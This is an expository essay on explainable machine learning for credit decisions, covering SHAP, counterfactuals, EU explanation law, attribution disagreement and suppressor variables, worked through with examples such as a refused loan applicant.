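Here β measures how reliably he picks the best action. The speaker, who knows the true situation, anticipates all this. She chooses the answer that will earn him the most, minus a cost for answers that are long or hard to follow. An explanation is good to the extent that it leaves the listener better off than silence would:

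goodness = expected reward after the explanation − expected reward without it

In one example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, a neighbor who also has a thatched roof, asks why. He thinks four explanations are equally likely: such fires depend on thatch alone, on drought alone, on both together, or on either one. In fact, they require both thatch and drought. Keeping his roof is worth 1 to Bob if thatch plays no part in causing fires and −1 if it does. Replacing it is worth 0.

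"Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" are both true, and each rules out one of Bob's four possibilities, so they are equally informative. But the answer about thatch is more useful for deciding about the roof. With β set to 1, the formula gives Bob a 73% chance of replacing the roof after hearing about the thatch, 58% after hearing about the drought and 62% if he hears nothing. The true statement about the drought would make him slightly more likely to choose badly than hearing nothing. The example depends on Bob sometimes making mistakes. If he always took the best bet, he would replace the roof whatever he heard, because thatch matters in most of the possibilities he considers.

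The communication model can also explain why experts give different accounts of one event. After a fatal road accident, a doctor may cite a haemorrhage, a barrister the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake and a town planner the tall shrubbery at the corner. Van Fraassen thought the kind of relevance changes from case to case. On the communication model, all four cite parts of the same causal story but choose different ones because their listeners have different decisions to make.

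Listeners also draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. In another example, Bob forgot Charlie's birthday last week, and today he arrives late to meet Charlie and finds him annoyed. Bob already knows that his lateness is one cause, but he doesn't know whether the birthday is another. When a friend tells him Charlie is annoyed "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday is not a cause, since otherwise she would have mentioned it.

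This inference is reasonable when the explanation comes from a helpful friend, but it is risky when it comes from software. The people who mistook the features in Alex's counterfactual for the most important ones may have assumed that the program had named what mattered most, as a helpful speaker would, when it had only found a set of changes that would alter the outcome.

A bank that writes to thousands of applicants cannot know what each has to decide. For a speaker in that position, the model's default is to cite the causes that would most reliably let the listener change the outcome. But the current model also assumes that the speaker knows the true causal situation and only wants to help, whereas the bank's staff don't fully understand their network and the bank has its own interests.

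### Does the purpose settle the test?

Freiesleben and König argue that once researchers choose a purpose for a method, its evaluation "follows naturally". If the method is meant for debugging, they should test whether it helps developers debug. If it is meant to teach them about the process that generated the data, they can do without human subjects by simulating a process with known properties and measuring how well the method recovers those properties. If it is meant to help refused applicants, they can either justify the criteria that a useful suggestion must meet or test the suggestions in experiments.

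Researchers can then use the same benchmark to compare methods that share a purpose. Freiesleben and König criticize benchmarks without a purpose, where researchers pick a formal property, design a method to score well on it, and then outscore methods built for something else.

The argument works for purposes as specific as these, but less well for trust, which several authors regard as the primary aim of XAI, according to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. If the purpose is to make users trust a model, the natural evaluation is to ask them how much they trust it, and an explanation can do well on that whether or not the model is any good. Gilpin and colleagues warn of systems that become "trusted without being trustworthy", and cite a 1978 finding by the psychologist Ellen Langer that people are satisfied with empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation.

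Freiesleben and König argue that an explanation should give people grounds for deciding whether to trust a model. They reject the goal of increasing trust, since an explanation may lead people to distrust the model. Helping people decide calls for a different test, such as whether users follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. A purpose can determine how an explanation is evaluated, but a vague one like "trust" has to be made precise first, and much of the disagreement is about how to do that.

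People also use methods for purposes that their inventors did not plan. The game theory behind SHAP, for example, later led Feldmann and colleagues to their hypothesis about caffeine. Freiesleben and König advise researchers to discard a technique if they cannot think of any context in which it would help someone. Researchers who followed this advice strictly could discard some methods whose uses nobody has seen yet. Freiesleben and König anticipate the objection that science may pursue knowledge for its own sake, and answer that, until researchers agree on what explainability is, only a purpose connects a technique to the real world.

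That condition seems right for calling something an explanation method, but too strict for publishing the mathematics. Under that condition, a new use needs a new test, because success at debugging is little evidence that a method helps refused applicants. Readers also invent uses, as some did when they took Alex's bar chart for advice, and a test of only the chart's intended purpose could easily miss that.

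### When giver and receiver want different things

In a cooperative setting, such as debugging or scientific research, everyone involved wants the most helpful explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with adversarial settings, where the giver and the receiver of an explanation have opposed interests. One of its main examples is a refused loan. If the applicant might use the explanation to argue that the refusal was discriminatory, the bank has a reason to give one that the applicant cannot contest.

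Explanations can justify trust or guide action only if they are true. Bordt and colleagues point out that, between people, someone who expects further dealings with a listener has a reason to be truthful, because a false explanation would cost them trust later. That incentive disappears if the bank and Alex deal with each other only once. The bank doesn't even need to lie, since post-hoc methods leave it so many choices:

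- **The method.** Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to one model's prediction about one person in US census data. SHAP attributed much of the prediction to age, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked capital gains highest.
- **The counterfactual.** In a German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.
- **The model.** They trained two models on the same credit data, with accuracies of 76% and 74%. For a typical applicant about whom the models agreed, fewer than half the counterfactuals that worked for the more accurate model also worked for the other.
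- **The comparison group.** SHAP compares an applicant with a reference population. In a constructed example with two groups, replacing the applicant's own group with the whole population moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

An outside examiner could check whether the bank's explanations match its model, but only if she can submit cases to the model and see the results. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can do that, she no longer needs the explanations, because she can test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions across groups on data she has chosen.

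The argument is more convincing for contesting a decision than for reapplying. Banks profit from customers who repay, so this one has some interest in telling Alex how to become one. Alex can also test a counterfactual, even if the bank picked it from a hundred. If his record reaches the stated values while the bank still uses the same network, his score must be 50, though the bank may not have mentioned an easier route. A hand-picked counterfactual is nearly useless for detecting discrimination, because the bank can pick one that avoids the suspicious feature.

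Freiesleben and König respond to work on manipulated explanations by saying that nobody can fool every method all the time, so the remedy is more varied evidence. This helps an examiner, who can run whatever methods she likes, but not Alex, who sees only what the bank sends him. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation methods, and insist only that she design and run them herself. So they disagree less about the methods than about who controls them. Buchholz's account can accommodate this if it specifies whose goal g is.

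### What EU law requires, and for whom

Bordt and colleagues complained in 2022 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its draft AI Act, a general law on AI, left the purpose of explanations unclear. Both have since become more definite.

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. It also lets them contest such decisions, but it mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage without the binding force of the articles. The Court of Justice of the EU clarified the right to information in February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to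 their data. It tied this right to their ability to contest the decision.

The Court would not accept a complicated formula as an explanation, but suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that objects that the information is a trade secret must disclose it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests.

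Article 13 of the AI Act has a different audience: deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. It requires providers of high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, to make the systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. In lending, this duty benefits the bank and its loan officers.

Article 86 gives people like Alex a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based on the output of most kinds of high-risk system. An affected person who believes such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be fully automated, so a loan officer's signature on the refusal would not remove the right.

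The GDPR duty already applies, but Article 13 of the AI Act does not yet. The *National Law Review* reports that an amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 and, for credit assessment, moved the start of the high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law firm White & Case describes the delay as covering most of the obligations in Chapter III, which contains Article 13. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may still apply from 2 August 2026. But Chapter III also contains the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and it is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before those rules apply.

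None of these provisions prescribes an explanation method. The Court's suggestion about different data resembles a counterfactual explanation, but a bank with a hundred possible counterfactuals would still choose which one to send. The judgment does let someone other than the bank examine more than the letter discloses, at least when the bank claims that its model is a trade secret.

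## What question does each method answer?

The Court of Justice's suggestion about different data implies the question of whether the decision would have changed if the applicant's record had been different. Most explanation methods come without such a specific question. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt and colleagues argue that researchers should state which questions a method answers, and that they can best learn how to do this from applied statistics.

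### Explanations as statistics of functions

A statistic turns something complicated into something simple. A country's median income, for example, replaces millions of incomes with one number. Explanation methods do the same to models. Bordt and colleagues define a statistic of a function as a map from a function f, a probability distribution D and a point x to a short vector of k numbers:

F: (f, D, x) → (F₁, …, Fₖ)

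In Alex's case, f is the network, D describes how common each kind of applicant is, x is his record, and the six bars of his chart form a vector with k = 6. Not every method uses all three inputs. For example, the gradient at x does not depend on D, and a model's error rate does not depend on x.

Few people would call an error rate an explanation, yet it fits the definition, as do measures of fairness. This is deliberate. Nearly every local post-hoc method is a statistic of a function, and its inventors still have to show that it is faithful or useful. Bordt and colleagues extend the idea to language models, where probes and SAEs summarise a network's activations. Researchers there usually look for a statistic that suits one particular network, whereas a post-hoc method applies the same statistic to every model. (Critics object that a purely descriptive summary of activations cannot establish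 what causes the output.)

SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which one could add the features, looks like this in the new notation:

φᵢ(f, D, x) = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ E(f | x_S, xᵢ) − E(f | x_S) ]

- φᵢ is the score of feature i, and d is the number of features.
- S is a set of features that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The sum Σ runs over every such set, including the empty one.
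- x_S stands for the values that the features in S have at the point x.
- E(f | x_S) is the model's average output over inputs from D that share those values. E(f | x_S, xᵢ) is the average over inputs that also share the value of feature i.
- The exclamation mark is the factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.

With six features, the sum for Alex's payment rate has 32 terms, one for each subset of the other five. The factorial fraction is the share of the 720 possible feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before the payment rate. When S has two features, this share is 2! × 3! / 720, or one in 60.

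### Three right answers about one approval

Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a steady job or a guarantor. Let x₁ be 1 if an applicant has a job and x₂ be 1 if they have a guarantor, so that f = x₁ OR x₂, where 1 means approval. Half of all applicants have a job and half have a guarantor, independently. Maya has both, so her point is (1, 1), and the lender approves her. How important was her guarantor to the decision?

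If the guarantor is removed, the lender still approves Maya because of her job, so the output does not change. The same is true if she keeps the guarantor and loses the job. On this measure, each feature has an effect of 0.

SHAP starts from the average output, which is 3/4 because the lender refuses only the quarter of applicants who have neither a job nor a guarantor. If SHAP adds the guarantor first, the expected output rises by 1/4, from 3/4 to 1. If it adds the job first, the expected output is already 1 and the guarantor contributes nothing. SHAP averages the two orders, so the guarantor's score is 1/8. By symmetry, the job also gets 1/8, and the two scores add up to the difference between Maya's output of 1 and the average.

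A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that the lender refuses. The only such input is (0, 0), so both features have to change.

Each of these results correctly answers a different question, though they contradict one another as answers to "How important was the guarantor?" The first question is whether the lender would have approved Maya without the guarantor. The second is how far the guarantor moves the expected decision, averaged over the orders in which one might learn the facts about Maya. The third is what it would take to turn the approval into a refusal. If her guarantor wants to withdraw, Maya needs the first answer. The second answer, 1/8, is useful for dividing up the difference between Maya and the average applicant, which people want to do less often.

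*Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar point by comparing a different pair of methods, Shapley values and minimal sufficient subsets, which are the smallest sets of features that are enough to determine the output. Maya's case has two such subsets, the job alone and the guarantor alone. The thesis concludes that even a trivial model can have two equally valid "ground truth" explanations.

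### When does a formula capture an ordinary idea?

Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic "has an interpretation" if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Counterfactual explanations meet this definition because they formalise the question of what would need to change to get a different prediction. It is also clear that Maya's counterfactual implies nothing about what other applicants would have to change.

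Readable models have similar limits. A generalised additive model (GAM) computes a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results. Anyone can see from the curves how changing one feature would affect a prediction. But checking whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group once a bank starts using it requires a fairness measure and data about the people concerned.

Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an ordinary idea, because the idea has no formal definition to compare the formula with. But philosophers have identified arguments that come close to proof, and Bordt and colleagues discuss two of them.

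The first is convergence, where several people formalise an idea in different ways and their attempts turn out to be equivalent. The standard example is computability. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described an imaginary machine, Alonzo Church used a notation for functions called the lambda calculus, and others defined the "general recursive" functions. All three definitions pick out the same functions, which is good evidence that they capture what people mean by "computable".

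In an argument by derivation, one lists the properties that any acceptable formalisation must have and proves that only one formula has them all. Cox's theorem, from 1946, derives the rules of probability in this way from conditions that reasonable degrees of belief should meet. Such a derivation is only as persuasive as its conditions, and it must leave no important choice open.

Feature attributions are supposed to formalise the idea of a feature's importance. Bordt and colleagues argue that attribution methods diverge, giving such different results that they cannot all formalise the same concept. That conclusion follows, but individual methods could still have an interpretation, because they might formalise different concepts, as the three calculations about Maya do. To reject a particular method, one has to show that its formula matches no question people ask, or that nobody has made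 the match clear.

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks can supply an interpretation. Nobody would compare the mean and the median across a collection of datasets to find out which describes incomes better. This is a good point about choosing the question, but once the question is fixed, statisticians do run simulations to see which of two estimators is more accurate. A benchmark can do the same for explanation methods.

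### Do SHAP's axioms settle the matter?

SHAP has the strongest claim to being derived from stated requirements. Lundberg and Lee require its scores to have three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores and the starting value add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets a score of zero. Consistency means that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present. They prove that only Shapley values have all three properties.

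But the theorem holds "for a given simplified input mapping", which means it assumes a rule for what the model outputs when some features are missing. Such a rule is needed because a network that expects six numbers cannot run on four. The rule is called the value function, and the three properties do not determine it.

Lundberg and Lee's own definition uses the conditional average in the formula above. To simplify the computation, they suggest treating the features as independent. This amounts to filling in the missing values at random from the whole population, which gives the interventional value function. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

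A small change to the example shows that the interventional and conditional versions can divide credit differently. Suppose a lender looks only at whether an applicant has a steady job, but the file also records whether they have a company pension. Half of all applicants have both, and the other half have neither. For an applicant with both, the output is 1, compared with an average of 1/2. The interventional version assigns the whole difference of 1/2 to the job and 0 to the pension, because changing the pension entry never changes the decision. The conditional version assigns 1/4 to each, because learning about the pension is as informative as learning about the job.

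Whether a feature like the pension deserves any credit is known as the indirect influence debate, which *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes. An engineer who wants to know which fields the model reads should get 0 for the pension. An investigator who wants to know whether approvals track pension status, perhaps because the feature stands in for age or race, has a use for the 1/4. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) sums up the choice in its title. (Suppressor variables, which improve predictions only by cancelling noise in other features, complicate it further.)

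Different comparisons can also produce different attributions that all satisfy the axioms. Some versions of SHAP replace missing features with those of a single reference case instead of averaging over a population. If the reference is an applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor, Maya's features get 1/2 each. If it is an applicant with a guarantor but no job, both get 0, since the lender would approve that person as well.

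Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that such variety makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". They propose the single-reference version and prove a uniqueness theorem for it, but someone still has to choose the reference. Sarpong and Commey think that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed, since the answer depends on which assumptions one prefers. But once the engineer has asked which fields the model reads, an attribution of 1/4 to the pension is wrong.

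### The same bar, opposite behaviour

Even with a fixed value function, the axioms may not suit the question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who uses an attribution to learn how a model behaves near a particular input, for instance whether raising a feature would raise the output. Their theorems apply to every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a comparison distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one.

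Alex's case can illustrate the main idea of the proof. Suppose his score of 31 depended only on his payment rate, and the average score were 55. Completeness then requires the bar for payment rate to be 31 − 55 = −24. Now suppose two models both give Alex 31, but near his payment rate, the score rises with the rate in one model and falls in the other. Adjusting each model for applicants far from Alex can make both averages 55. Alex then gets the same bar from both, although paying more promptly would raise his score under one model and lower it under the other.

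Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a result about hypothesis tests. Suppose the user looks at the attribution and decides between "rising" and "falling". Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all rising models, that the user correctly decides on "rising", and let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all falling models, of correctly deciding on "falling". Then for any complete and linear method and any decision rule:

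specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

No rule based on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 + 0.5. The result requires a feature that varies continuously, a comparison distribution that reaches beyond the neighbourhood in question, and a class of models flexible enough to include piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models do not, and their attributions can be perfectly informative.

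The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not how often training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that they are not rare. First, they prove that for a very simple family of curves, ax^n − x with a drawn at random, the attribution and the slope differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time under certain conditions. Second, they trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they checked whether attributions revealed which direction of change would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to a feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables but failed on others, and no method did well on images.

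These tests suit local methods because they concern changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, while SHAP compares the case with a whole population. SHAP's scores may be good at dividing up the difference from the average, but the experiments show that they are a poor guide to what a small change would do, although some readers of Alex's bar chart used them that way. The axioms therefore better support using SHAP to answer "How does this case differ from the average?" than "What should I change?".

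Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering the second question directly by running the model on many altered inputs. For models whose output changes no faster than their input, they calculate how many runs are enough to detect whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by 1%. By their formula, five random trials find such an effect in a single feature more than 90% of the time. For ten features that may change together, the number is about 20,000, because the number of trials grows exponentially with the number of features. Alex's ICE curves, which vary one feature at a time, are a version of the single-feature case.

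*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It avoids the problem by scoring groups of features instead of individual ones. In Maya's case, a score for the job and the guarantor together would show that the approval depends on the pair, even though removing either one alone changes nothing.

### The disagreement problem

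In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) studied how often methods conflict in practice. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies, 22 of whom almost always used several methods on the same prediction. 21 of the 25 had often seen methods disagree. The data scientists were most bothered when methods named different top features or gave the same feature opposite signs. All but one thought the raw numbers were not comparable, since LIME returns the weights of a fitted formula and SHAP returns Shapley values, but they still expected the rankings to match.

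Gradients and SHAP values need not agree, because a gradient measures the prediction's sensitivity to a feature, while a SHAP value measures the feature's contribution to the prediction. For a linear model with independent features, the gradient with respect to a feature is its weight w, while its SHAP value is w times the difference between the applicant's value and the feature's average.

Krishna and colleagues then compared six attribution methods on four datasets. They trained a neural network on COMPAS, a seven-feature dataset about criminal defendants, to predict whether a defendant was high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions, with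 a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

Some of the measures are easier to satisfy than they look. For example, one measure counts how many features two methods share in their top five. COMPAS has only seven features, so any two top-five lists must share at least three.

On the COMPAS dataset, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the input. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. The first pair measures sensitivities, and the second measures contributions. At least on this dataset, then, much of the disagreement seems to come from methods measuring different quantities.

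Data scientists rarely resolved the conflicts that way. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. When a disagreement involved SHAP, participants chose it about two-thirds of the time. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the result matched their intuition. One participant considered what the method measures, and doubted that a gradient "holds anywhere other than very locally". Of the 14 who said they met disagreements at work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure of faithfulness.

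Later research traces the disagreement to more specific causes. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes it to how methods fill in missing features and how they handle features that act together. It also searches for regions of the data where methods agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), which examines models that detect floods in radar images, notes that a single method can give different explanations when its settings change. Differences can also come from the type of model being explained. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets and found that models of different types can make equivalent predictions and still receive different attributions, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn about the world from one model's attributions.

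Researchers disagree about how to handle conflicting explanations. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the goals of training, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. This may produce models for which several questions have similar answers, but it does not help explain a model already in use. *XALIGN* (2026) treats disagreement as a source of insight into the model. In Maya's case, each feature alone has zero effect, but the counterfactual changes both. Only a reader who knows what each method computes can conclude from these results that either feature can substitute for the other.

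### How data scientists read the charts

Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested that knowledge in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). They planted faults in 1994 US census data used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. For example, they changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners. They gave 11 data scientists a trained model and either SHAP's charts or a GAM's curves, then asked questions designed to reveal the faults.

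Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues, yet rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it."

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some participants saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Only 5.6% of all participants could accurately describe what the score axis meant in a chart of a single prediction, although all had access to a tutorial. More than half did not understand it at all, and many thought it showed the model's prediction. The marking was strict, since repeating the axis title did not count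 as accurate. People who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. More experienced participants were also more accurate and more reluctant to deploy the model.

Bordt and colleagues compare such mistakes with the long history of misread p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis, usually that there is no effect, is true. Scientists often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true, which can be very different. In an invented example, researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are correct, and detect 80 of the real effects. At the usual threshold of 0.05, they will also get about 45 false alarms from the other 900. About 36% of their significant results are therefore false, while someone who misread the p-values would expect at most 5%.

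Trained scientists still misinterpret the p-value, even though it has a precise, agreed meaning. Bordt and colleagues expect worse misinterpretation of statistics that have no interpretation at all, because there is no correct reading to teach. SHAP is perhaps in between. Its score has an exact definition, which is why Kaur and colleagues could mark their participants' descriptions right or wrong, but the score has no agreed link to the everyday word "important". Common misreadings therefore include taking a score of zero to mean that a feature is irrelevant, or that a model with a zero score for a protected characteristic must be fair. The second is a mistake because, as in the pension example, an interventional score of 0 for the pension is compatible with a lender that refuses everybody without one.

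### Do lay users need statistics?

One could object that Alex wants an answer rather than a statistic. Many researchers hope a model will one day explain a decision as a person would, by giving its reasons when asked. Bordt and colleagues consider the similarity between human and algorithmic explanations superficial. They expect most explanation methods to be useful mainly to experts, as regression tables are, and think no single statistic will capture anything as broad as trust.

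Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024), in *What do algorithms explain?*, start from the lay user instead. They imagine Alice, whose spam filter has just flagged an email, and list seven questions she might reasonably ask. These include why the filter flagged this email, whether it works like her old filter, why it disagrees with her, and what distinguishes spam from normal email in general. The researchers conclude that current XAI algorithms can help only with questions that reduce to one question, how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that mean something to people. Alice's question about spam in general, for example, may not reduce to this one, because it need not be about the filter.

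This supports part of the objection, since these methods don't compute many of the things lay people want to know. It is also a reason to be exact about what each method does compute. In *Statistics and explainability*, Ghidini (2024) proposes defining every explanation as a statistical quantity, estimating it from data, and reporting its uncertainty. Researchers could then check an explanation against simulated data in which the true value is known, without asking people whether it looks right. Ghidini acknowledges that a correct estimate may still be of little use, and that judging usefulness may require asking people.

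Lay users rely on statistics all the time without calculating them. A forecast of a 70% chance of rain comes from a complicated procedure, but someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the result. A bank could divide the work the same way. Its experts would choose the statistic that matches Alex's question and check the calculation, and Alex would receive a sentence stating the result.

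Counterfactuals are the most promising candidates. Bordt and colleagues think people can interpret them without specialised knowledge, but this seems slightly optimistic, since most participants in the interviews about Alex misread his counterfactual as the main reasons for his score. The explanation would therefore have to include the question as well as the answer, for instance by telling Alex that these changes would have raised his score to 50 but are not a list of the reasons it was 31.

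## When is a feature attribution correct?

The bank can check the sentence it sends Alex by entering the listed changes into the network. The sentence is correct if his score rises to 50. A bar chart is harder to check because it isn't obvious what would make a bar the wrong length. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that the inventors of popular attribution methods have mostly failed to specify this.

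Some critics argue that researchers tend to design an algorithm first and look for uses afterwards. The LIME paper, for example, did not define which features the method should highlight. In practice, whatever LIME returns counts as correct, so no test could show that it is wrong. Axioms do not fill this gap. A common one requires a score of zero for any feature the model ignores, which is a sensible check but does not determine what scores the other features should get.

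People nevertheless draw definite conclusions from the scores. Haufe and colleagues discuss several purposes that researchers claim for attribution, and each needs an assumption:

| Purpose | A typical conclusion | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Validating a model | The network gave weight to healthy tissue, so its cancer diagnosis is unreliable | In a sound model, only features related to cancer get high scores |
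| Validating data | The photographer's watermark has a high score, so it must be more common in one class of picture | Only features related to the class get high scores |
| Discovery | This gene has a high score, so it may play a part in the disease | A high score indicates a real association with the disease |
| Finding what to change | This medication has a high score, so a different dose would improve survival | The feature affects survival itself, and not only the prediction |

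All four require at least that a feature with a high score is statistically related to the target, the quantity that the model learns to predict. Haufe and colleagues call this the statistical association property. A method has it if every feature that gets a non-zero score is statistically dependent on the target. The property does not guarantee that a score is correct, since its size could still be wrong. Researchers can test whether a method has the property, and many popular methods do not.

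### How an unrelated feature improves a prediction

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a doctor who measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether he has diabetes. The patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simulated data, the glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4 × C + 40 × Y + noise

where C is the amount of carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 if not. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in these data. Even so, the doctor needs to know about the breakfast to interpret the reading. On their figures, a reading of 135 after an average breakfast (C = 60) implies a 66% chance of diabetes. After a larger one (C = 80), the same reading implies only 7%, because the food accounts for more of the glucose.

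Breakfast is a suppressor variable here, a feature unrelated to the target that still improves prediction because it cancels noise in another feature. Haufe and colleagues think suppressors are common. For instance, a disease might depend on blood pressure and not on age, but a model would still need a patient's age to determine whether their blood pressure is unusual. When Martin and Haufe computed Shapley values for the breakfast data, large breakfasts got negative scores, as if they protected people against diabetes.

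Two simpler cases allow exact calculation. In Example A, the target Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two features:

X1 = Y + N1

X2 = N2

N1 and N2 are normally distributed noise with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. X2 contains nothing but noise, so on its own it predicts Y no better than a coin toss. But N2 tends to be high when N1 is high, which makes X2 a guide to how much noise to subtract from X1. The best estimate of N1 is X2 multiplied by 0.8 × √0.8 / √0.5, or about 1.01. The best classifier therefore computes

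X1 − 1.01 × X2

and predicts 1 if the result is positive. The subtraction reduces the variance of the noise from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.288, which raises accuracy from 86.8% to 96.9%. The weight on X2, which is independent of the target, is slightly larger in size than the weight on X1.

In Example B, X1 = Y − X2, and X2 is again independent of Y. The best model adds the two features and recovers Y exactly. For example, suppose a scale reads 3 kg too low and someone has recorded the error. Adding the error (X2) to a reading of 67 kg (X1) gives the true weight of 70 kg (Y). The error is unrelated to the person's weight, yet it has the same coefficient in the formula as the reading.

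### Which methods give the suppressor a score?

*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the output of the main methods for Example A. Most give X2 a non-zero score. The gradient returns the model's weights, so X2's score is −1.01 times X1's. LIME fits a linear model to the original model, which is already linear, so it finds nearly the same weights. Interventional SHAP also computes its scores from the weights. A counterfactual explanation changes both features. For a case with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0, reaching the nearest point on the boundary between the classes means lowering X1 by 0.49 and raising X2 by 0.50.

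These methods give X2 a score because they use only the model, whose formula contains X2. They would return the same weights if X1 and X2 had independent noise and the best classifier were still X1 − 1.01 × X2, but a low X2 would then be evidence for Y = 1 by itself.

Conditional SHAP accounts for correlations in the data, but it gives X2 a score too. If it adds X2 first, the expected output stays the same, because X2 alone is uninformative. If it adds X1 first, adding X2 then changes the expected output, as the breakfast changes what the doctor concludes from a glucose reading. SHAP averages over both orders, so X2 gets half of that change.

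A few methods give X2 exactly zero. The "pattern" method, which Haufe and others proposed in 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In Example A this covariance is zero, because the subtraction removes from the output everything that X2 could predict. Marginal plots, which show the model's average output for each value of a feature, are flat for X2 for the same reason. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the pattern method to local explanations.

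Whitening, which removes correlations from the data before training, may avoid the problem, depending on the method. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compares several whitening methods on a problem like Example A, and only partial regression removes the suppressor's influence.

### What removal tests measure

Researchers often check attributions by removing features. In pixel flipping, for example, they blank out the pixels with the highest scores and see whether the model's performance falls quickly. If it does, they call the attribution faithful.

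In Example A, removing X2 lowers accuracy from 96.9% to 86.8%, so X2 is important by this test. A related measure, permutation importance, shuffles a feature's values among the cases. Shuffling X2 lowers accuracy more than removing it does, to about 81%, because the classifier then subtracts the wrong noise from each case. An attribution that scored X2 at zero would do badly on both tests, even though X2 is independent of the target.

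Wilming and colleagues conclude that such tests are themselves attribution methods and cannot establish that another method is correct. The tests are still useful if the bank is considering whether to stop paying for a piece of data, because they measure how much accuracy it would lose without that data, whatever the reason.

### Does it matter that the model uses the feature?

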